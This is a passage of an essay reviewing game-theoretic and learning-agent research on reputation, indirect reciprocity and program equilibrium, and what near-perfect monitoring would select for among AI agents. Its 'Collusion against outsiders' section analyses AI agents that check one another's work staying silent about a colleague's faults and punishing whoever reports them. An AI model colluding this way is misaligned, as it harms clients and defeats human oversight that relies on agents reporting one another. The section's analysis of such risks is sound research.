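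Between two partners who remember the last round, the learners most often settled on win-stay lose-shift, which is stable if γ > c/(b − c), a threshold of 1/2 with the same payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of this strategy in people, so learning agents and people may not be good stand-ins for each other. Tit-for-tat was not stable, because a patient partner learns to help it unconditionally and an impatient one learns always to refuse. Geng and colleagues also let agents choose among whole strategies rather than single acts. The agents moved from refusing to tit-for-tat, then to its generous version, and then kept cycling among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional help and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to complete, whereas in the evolutionary models this kind of drift lets refusers return.

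#### Why reputation is hard to learn

Stability guarantees only that agents who have learned to cooperate will continue. Learning to cooperate is harder, because the reward for a good reputation comes late and from strangers. Suppose Anna helps Ben and immediately loses c. Ben posts a favourable signal about her. Some rounds later, Clara reads it and helps Anna, who only then receives b. Many other acts and signals have occurred in between, so Anna has no obvious way to tell what earned her Clara's help.

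Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. To solve it, their learner builds its own models of how the others act and judge, using only public observations. It can then trace how a small change in its behaviour would affect signals and reputations, and through them the help it eventually receives, instead of waiting to see what happens. When placed among opponents with fixed norms, either simple standing or stern judging, a single learner reached 99 per cent of the benchmark for full cooperation, as much as it did with direct access to its opponents' actual rules.

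Four standard learning methods failed on every task that required treating recipients differently, settling on the same output whatever the situation. Ordinary trial and error can therefore fail to find a norm even when that norm is the best response to everyone else's behaviour. Lin and colleagues cite a similar result from Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), in which learners with public reputations did not start to cooperate unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward. The opponents in Lin and colleagues' experiments never change, so the experiments do not test stability or the harder case in which everybody learns at once.

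#### How far opinions travel

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied who hears about an agent's behaviour. Each agent forms private opinions of the agents it can see, then averages them with the opinions of everyone within a certain distance. Opinions stay private when this distance is zero and spread by word of mouth when it is intermediate. When it is unlimited, everyone shares the same information, as on a marketplace with public ratings.

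One of the two games was a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 2, in which Wu and Silva reshuffled the groups every round. In the other, Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back only if some remain nearby, and they can use a beam to disable one another temporarily. In earlier experiments with Harvest, agents first picked the fields bare and later learned to save the apples by shooting their competitors. Wu and Silva found that how widely opinions spread affected cooperation in both games. In Harvest, spreading opinions also made the agents less aggressive and raised their earnings from apples.

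However, Wu and Silva made reputation part of the agents' reward, so the agents gained from a good reputation even if nobody acted on it. In models of indirect reciprocity, a good reputation is valuable only because others help those who have one, and rival strategies can break that link. *Gossip Agents* therefore shows how the spread of information changes learning when a good reputation already has value, but not whether the norm that gives it value would last.

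## What near-perfect monitoring among AI agents would select for

None of the experiments described so far tests which norms would survive among AI agents whose every act is recorded. The claims below are inferences from the models, and the calculations are illustrations, not forecasts. They use b = 3 and c = 1 unless otherwise stated.

### The conditions of near-perfect monitoring

Near-perfect monitoring combines at least five conditions, and a system can meet some of them without the others.

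| Condition | Effect in the models | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A log covers every act | Donors can recognize refusers | Refusing pays if donors know fewer than a third of reputations |
| Errors are rare | Cooperation needs a b/c only slightly above 1 | Helpful agents get bad reputations and refusers get good ones |
| Judges agree | Agents can predict how others will judge a refusal | Disagreements spread from one agent to another |
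| Records persist | A bad reputation lasts long enough to matter | Refusers can wait for the mark to disappear |
| Agents can't shed their identities | A bad record follows the agent | Refusers register again, and honest newcomers pay for it |

A company that hosts agents could meet the first condition by storing every transaction. That would also remove most perception errors, since observers could look up what happened. But an agent might still fail to help because a payment system was down, and a judge might still misread an accurate record.

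The last condition is harder to meet for software than for people, because an operator can restart an agent under a new name or run a thousand copies of it. Records could instead be kept for each operator. One agent's refusal would then damage the reputation of all the operator's agents, so even an agent created for a single task would have a reason to help if it cared about the operator's future business.

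Zhu and colleagues doubt that decentralized systems can usually monitor every act in public, because no agent there may be able to look up what all the others have done. It is probably easiest to achieve on a platform that one company controls, and that company could also decide what counts as good behaviour.

### Two societies with the same log

Suppose two societies of AI agents keep identical and complete logs. Everyone follows stern judging, and one verdict in a thousand is wrong. In the first society, a single judge publishes a verdict on the donor after every act, and all agents adopt it. In the second, each agent reads the log and reaches its own verdicts.

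In the first society, a wrong verdict about Ben does little damage, because everyone agrees that refusing him is justified. In the second, disagreements spread as they did among the three stern judges earlier. By the same calculation, two agents who start in full agreement disagree about roughly a sixth of the others after everyone has been a donor 100 times, and about 43 per cent of them after 500 times. That is close to the long-run level of one half, at which Murase and Hilbe found stern judging unstable.

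The table compares stern judging with simple standing, using Murase and Hilbe's conditions.

| | Stern judging | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared verdict** | | |
| Rate of help | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Stable if b/c is | above 1.002 | above 1.002 |
| **Separate verdicts** | | |
| Rate of help | 50% | 99.8% |
| Stable if b/c is | never | between about 1 and 2 |

At a ratio of 3, neither norm is stable in the second society, but simple standing fails less badly because the strategies that invade it help others. Under stern judging, a more accurate log would only delay the disorder, which could still come quickly among software agents that interact hundreds of times a day.

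Running on the same model doesn't guarantee that agents will agree. Copies that receive exactly the same information and always respond to it in the same way will agree, even when they are wrong. But if their prompts, memories or random choices differ, they can make separate mistakes, and the resulting disagreements can spread.

Models from different companies would disagree more. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had language models read pairs of written strategies and decide whether one agent would share money with the other. Three models from two companies each ruled on the same 81 cases, and any two agreed on 94 to 98 per cent. In all the disputed cases, the models disagreed about how to classify the way a strategy treats other agents, and stern judging depends on agreement about much the same kind of question. If two judges split at random on 4 per cent of verdicts,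 agents using stern judging would disagree about 44 per cent of one another's reputations after 25 turns each. This calculation shows only how fast a small difference could grow, because Glass's judges disagreed about particular borderline cases, not at random.

A society with separate judges could solve the problem by making one verdict binding. It could also log what the donor thought of the recipient at the time, so that observers could judge a refusal from the donor's point of view. People can rarely verify what someone else thought, but AI agents' stored records might make this possible, as long as the agents couldn't falsify them.

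### Does better monitoring favour harsh norms?

There is a good argument that near-perfect monitoring would favour strict norms. With fewer errors, fewer honest agents get bad reputations, so harsh penalties fall mostly on agents that deliberately refused to help. If all three error rates fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the benefit-to-cost ratio required for stern judging drops from 1.54 to 1.004.

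Better monitoring also removes much of the benefit of forgiveness. Suppose two partners play generous tit-for-tat and forgive only one refusal in a hundred. If 1 per cent of their acts go wrong, they help each other in 66 per cent of rounds. If only one act in 10,000 goes wrong, they do so in 99 per cent of rounds with the same forgiveness. They still need a little forgiveness, because tit-for-tat without it breaks down even when errors are rare.

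Glass's experiment gives the argument some further support. An agent either splits an endowment equally with another agent or keeps it all. Payoffs rise less than proportionally with money, so sharing lowers the giver's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the other agent's by 3.43, a ratio of about 5. Each agent's strategy is a short text that everyone can read, and a language model applies it. Glass tested nine strategies and then calculated which would become common if authors or selection strongly favoured higher payoffs.

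Strategies that shared only with certain agents did best, but they differed in how they treated unconditional givers, the agents that share with everyone. The harshest strategy, Cooperation Coalition, did not share with unconditional givers because their generosity also rewards exploiters. Another, Chivalry, treated each agent as that agent would treat an unconditional giver, so it punished agents that exploited unconditional givers.

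About 80 per cent of random starting mixtures ended with harsh enforcement, and the unconditional givers nearly died out. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry survived and so did the givers, at about a sixth of the population. From an even start, the harsh strategy gained an early lead because it could take from four strategies that went on sharing with it, while Chivalry could take from only two. The protective outcome could last only if the ratio was above 4. It also disappeared when about a tenth of the authors cared only about total welfare.

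These results depend on the nine strategies in the pool. Harshness did not make the agents better off. In both outcomes, almost all of them shared, and total welfare differed by only 0.3 per cent.

Glynatsi and colleagues derived the same stability threshold for simple standing and stern judging under public assessment, so monitoring good enough to make one stable makes the other stable too. This is also evidence against the idea that monitoring requires harsh norms.

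Better monitoring can weaken selection for harshness. Stern judging's extra penalty for unconditional helpers applies only when they meet bad recipients, who are rare when errors are rare. With all error rates at 2 per cent, this penalty is about 0.11 per turn as donor. If the only errors are wrong verdicts, at a rate of one in a thousand, it falls to 0.003 per turn. In a population of a hundred agents, chance would probably outweigh a difference that small.

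The extra penalty would matter more if operators kept introducing agents that refused to help. Bad recipients would then be common even if every verdict were accurate, and stern judging would again be better than simple standing at keeping out unconditional helpers. Near-perfect monitoring therefore allows a harsh norm to survive, but whether selection favours one depends more on how many new refusers arrive than on how accurate the log is.

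### When everyone makes the same mistake

A shared judge prevents disagreements from spreading, but it also makes errors harder to notice. When agents judge separately, a disagreement about another agent shows that somebody may be wrong. If everyone adopts the same wrong verdict, there is no disagreement to give anyone a reason to check it.

Suppose the judge has wrongly condemned Ben, and Anna has private evidence that he deserves help. Under simple standing, helping him lowers her payoff by 1 but leaves her good reputation intact. Under stern judging, she also loses that reputation, which is worth 3. Stern judging therefore discourages help that could sustain Ben until someone corrects the verdict.

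How long the mistake lasts depends on how long the record keeps each verdict. If each verdict replaces the last, Ben recovers at his next turn as donor. If bad marks are permanent and one verdict in a thousand wrongly creates one, about 10 per cent of agents that always behave well have a mark after 100 turns, and 63 per cent have one after 1,000. Permanent marks are therefore unsuitable for agents that act very often, even if errors are very rare.

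Shared judges can also make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose a judge is accurate about most agents but often misreads those that describe their acts in an unfamiliar format, and gives them the opposite of the verdict they deserve with probability m. Helping raises such an agent's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2m, so helping pays only if

(1 − 2m)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that the judge misreads more than a third of the time does better by refusing everyone. Its refusals then appear to confirm that agents of its kind are unhelpful. If there are few agents of its kind, a society-wide average error rate could hide this problem completely.

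A society might reduce such mistakes and still keep its agents in agreement by asking several judges and publishing only the majority verdict, which every agent would accept. As with cross-checked gossip, this works only if the judges' errors are independent. Three copies of one model would share many errors, so the judges would need to reach their verdicts in different ways.

### How monitoring can stabilize harmful norms

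Besides norms of helping, good monitoring can enforce demands that benefit nobody. Suppose that each time agents are the donor, they must help recipients with good reputations and also destroy 1.9 units of their own payoff. Anyone who doesn't do both gets a bad reputation and receives no help. Over one turn in each role, an agent that obeys gains 3 from being helped, loses 1 by helping and destroys 1.9, which leaves 0.1. A lone agent that disobeys gets nothing, so everyone obeys, although each would earn 2 if the society stopped requiring agents to destroy payoff.

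Better monitoring lets a society demand more. If all three error rates are 10 per cent, the expected loss of reputation is worth about 1.94, so the pointless part of the demand can be at most 0.94. If errors are negligible, the pointless part can be almost 2, which is the entire gain from cooperation.

This is an example of what game theorists call the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. If players care enough about the future and can see one another's actions well enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes a society will reach.

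Glynatsi and colleagues similarly find that norms that are evolutionarily stable in the strict sense can support any level of cooperation, because stability depends on how much an act changes the chance of a good reputation, not on how high that chance is. For example, suppose observers approve of 40 per cent of correct acts and no wrong ones. In the long run, 40 per cent of agents have a good reputation, and agents help 40 per cent of the time. This is stable at b/c = 3, because helping a good recipient still brings an expected benefit of 1.2 at a cost of 1. Always refusing to help also remains stable, however closely agents are monitored.

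#### Punishing those who fail to punish

As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish benefit everyone at a loss to themselves, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can do better. This could limit what punishment can enforce, but Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that strategies can overcome the problem by also punishing people who fail to punish. Once such a strategy is common, people lose less by obeying and punishing than they would from being punished for not doing so.

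The "anything else" in the title means that the same threats can stabilize any behaviour the group requires, even a costly one that benefits nobody. Stern judging has a similar structure, since it penalizes donors who help someone they should have refused.

#### Collusion against outsiders

A norm can also benefit the agents who follow it and harm everyone else. Suppose AI agents check one another's work for a client. An agent that keeps quiet about a colleague's fault gives up a bonus of 1, saves the colleague 3 and costs the client 10, for a combined loss of 8. Between the agents, this is the donation game with b/c = 3. The client's loss doesn't appear in any of the stability conditions, so a norm that sustains helpfulness can sustain silence about faults equally well.

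In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) identify a problem for AI oversight methods that rely on agents to check one another. In their models, agents that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation, but cooperation between agents that should report each other is collusion.

Who does the monitoring therefore matters. Agents that share a complete log of reports can punish whoever reported a fault, so increasing transparency for everyone at once could make the client worse off. They can't do this if the client sees everything they do but they can't tell who made the report. The client could also raise the bonus above 3, so that an agent loses more by staying silent than its silence saves the colleague.

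### Agents that can read each other's code

People have to infer a stranger's intentions from past behaviour. Programs might be able to inspect each other directly, in which case they could cooperate without any log. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Consider a program with this rule:

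1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If the two are identical, help.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

If both players submit it, each earns 2 in the simultaneous donation game. A player who submits anything else gets no help and earns at most 0. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without reputations or future meetings.

Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for such programs. The players agree on an outcome and all submit the same text, which specifies each player's part in that outcome. If one player submits a different text, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce. Any achievable outcome that gives each player at least this minimum can be an equilibrium. Reading code therefore widens the range of possible norms much as repeated play does, and the range again includes harmful outcomes.

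The identical-text rule is fragile, because a single extra space would turn help into refusal. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to behaviour instead. It helps outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. The chance of helping outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. With ε at 5 per cent, a chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average and always ends in help.

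This program has a familiar limit. If the other program helps with probability p, it receives help with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Helping more often therefore pays only if (1 − ε)b > c, or

ε < 1 − c/b.

This is the same ceiling as for forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, and for the same reason.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that simulation makes cooperation more robust because two programs that behave alike are treated alike, even if their code differs. A program can also search for a proof that the other will help. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight simple programs, some of which used proofs or simulations, with the same payoffs as the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though universal refusal was still an equilibrium.

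They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. As the information improved, cooperation rose abruptly at a certain level of transparency, where the share of populations that cooperated fully went from none to all. Programs that demanded stronger evidence before helping needed more transparency. Like the results of Axelrod's tournaments, these results depend on which programs were included. Glass points out that for any strategy, someone could write another that recognizes it and singles it out, so no strategy is best against every possible rival.

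Language models make code reading more practical, although less exact. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that examined the opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies because exact methods are hard to apply. A model may misread a strategy, which is a new source of assessment error.

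If agents could read each other's code, an agent whose code still showed that it would refuse to help could not escape a bad reputation by changing its name. An honest agent would not suffer for an old accident. Observers could also learn why an agent had refused somebody, so justified refusals would be easier to recognize. But agents would need proof that the code they read is the code that will run. For an agent based on a neural network, they would also need to predict behaviour from millions or billions of weights, or rely on tests and written descriptions.

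### Those who cannot reciprocate

A norm can survive selection without being morally good. The most serious worry is about those who have nothing to offer or withhold. The folk theorem requires only that players get at least what they could secure if everyone else acted against them, so someone who can secure nothing may get nothing. Animals and future people are in this position, as are people too ill or too poor to give anything that others want. An AI agent that can't refuse a request may also be in a weak position, since others get its help whether or not they treat it well.

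Monitoring doesn't solve this problem directly. Glass asks when an author would want an agent to be generous to recipients who never return it. If the author gives a weight λ to total welfare and the rest to the agent's own payoff, generosity is worthwhile only if

λ > c/b.

At Glass's ratio of about 5, this weight is about 20 per cent, and at a ratio of 3 it is a third. The condition resembles the one for reputation, q > c/b, where q is the share of reputations that donors know. Better monitoring raises q, which can lead even selfish agents to help those who can reciprocate, but it does not raise λ.

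But reciprocity can still protect people who can't reciprocate if they count as good under the norm. Suppose a fifth of recipients can never act as donors, and observers condemn anyone who refuses to help them. A donor who refuses one saves 1 but loses a good reputation worth about 2.4, so even a selfish donor would help. The reputation is worth that much because only four fifths of recipient turns go to agents who can also be donors. Monitoring that can enforce almost any norm can make this one stable, as well as harmful ones.

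However, selection does not favor societies that adopt the inclusive norm. If donors help everyone, agents who can reciprocate earn an average of 1.4 per donor turn. If donors exclude the fifth who can't, those who can earn 1.6. Total welfare is higher in the inclusive society, at 2.0 against 1.6, but the extra welfare goes to agents who can't help the society compete. An exclusive society could therefore grow faster or attract more agents, even though the inclusive norm is stable within its own group.

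The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell answer a similar worry about human morality in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They point out that many people now recognize moral claims that don't depend on the ability to reciprocate, including those of animals. They argue that accounts of morality as an adaptation for cooperation within groups can't fully explain this change. In their view, people tend to become more exclusive when they face threats such as disease, scarcity and conflict, and can become more inclusive when they are secure.

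This is a good reason to doubt that selection for reciprocity fixes the limits of moral concern, but a weaker reason to be confident about AI agents. Human inclusiveness draws on sympathy and moral argument as well as security, and agents would need to get something comparable from their training. Competition could also keep agents in conditions more like scarcity than security.

Another reply is that those with power may care about those without it. *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses whether people with different values could reach good outcomes through bargaining. For example, someone who cares about animals could offer others something they want in return for treating animals well. Chivalry applies a similar idea to Glass's game, because how others treat an agent depends on how it treats the defenceless.

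Such protection is only as strong as the protectors' bargaining position. Chivalry usually lost unless it began with an advantage over its harsher rival, and some groups may have no one to speak for them. MacAskill also argues that advanced AI could make early decisions about values and institutions last for a very long time. If so, later generations might have little chance to correct an exclusive norm that became stable early.

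### Who does the selecting

Norms could spread among AI agents as they do in evolutionary models, because agents that follow them earn more, but developers and buyers can also choose norms deliberately.

Developers have the most direct influence because they shape how agents judge and act through training, and they may provide the judge that everyone else uses. Evolutionary stability protects a norm against rare alternatives, but a developer can change millions of agents in one update. Such an update could restore cooperation as well as undermine it. When everyone else refuses to help, a few discriminators can't make a good reputation valuable enough to justify helping. If discriminators make up a share s of the population, a good reputation is worth sb, so helping is worthwhile once s exceeds c/b, leaving errors aside. With b = 3 and c = 1, a developer that supplies more than a third of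 all agents could make helping worthwhile.

Some models already treat the people who write agents as the players. In Tennenholtz's model, programmers choose the programs, and in equilibrium no programmer wants to submit a different one. Glass shows that the mathematics of a population under selection can also describe writers who each choose a strategy while expecting the others to reason in the same way. In this version, writers can avoid a bad strategy without generations of agents or actual losses, but they must predict fairly well which strategies they will face.

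Buyers select the agents that serve them best. This may favour agents with good reputations, since others will deal with them on better terms. It may also favour agents that exploit third parties or collude profitably, unless buyers care about those effects or have to pay for them. A buyer who can read the logs could reject such agents, but selection by buyers who compare only prices and results would be much like selection in the models.

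Competition among agents matters most when operators select agents by earnings alone, for example by keeping the most profitable ones and copying their settings. The payoffs in the models then determine which norms spread, regardless of harm to anyone outside the game. Developers and buyers can change that result by counting the harm when they decide which agents to keep.
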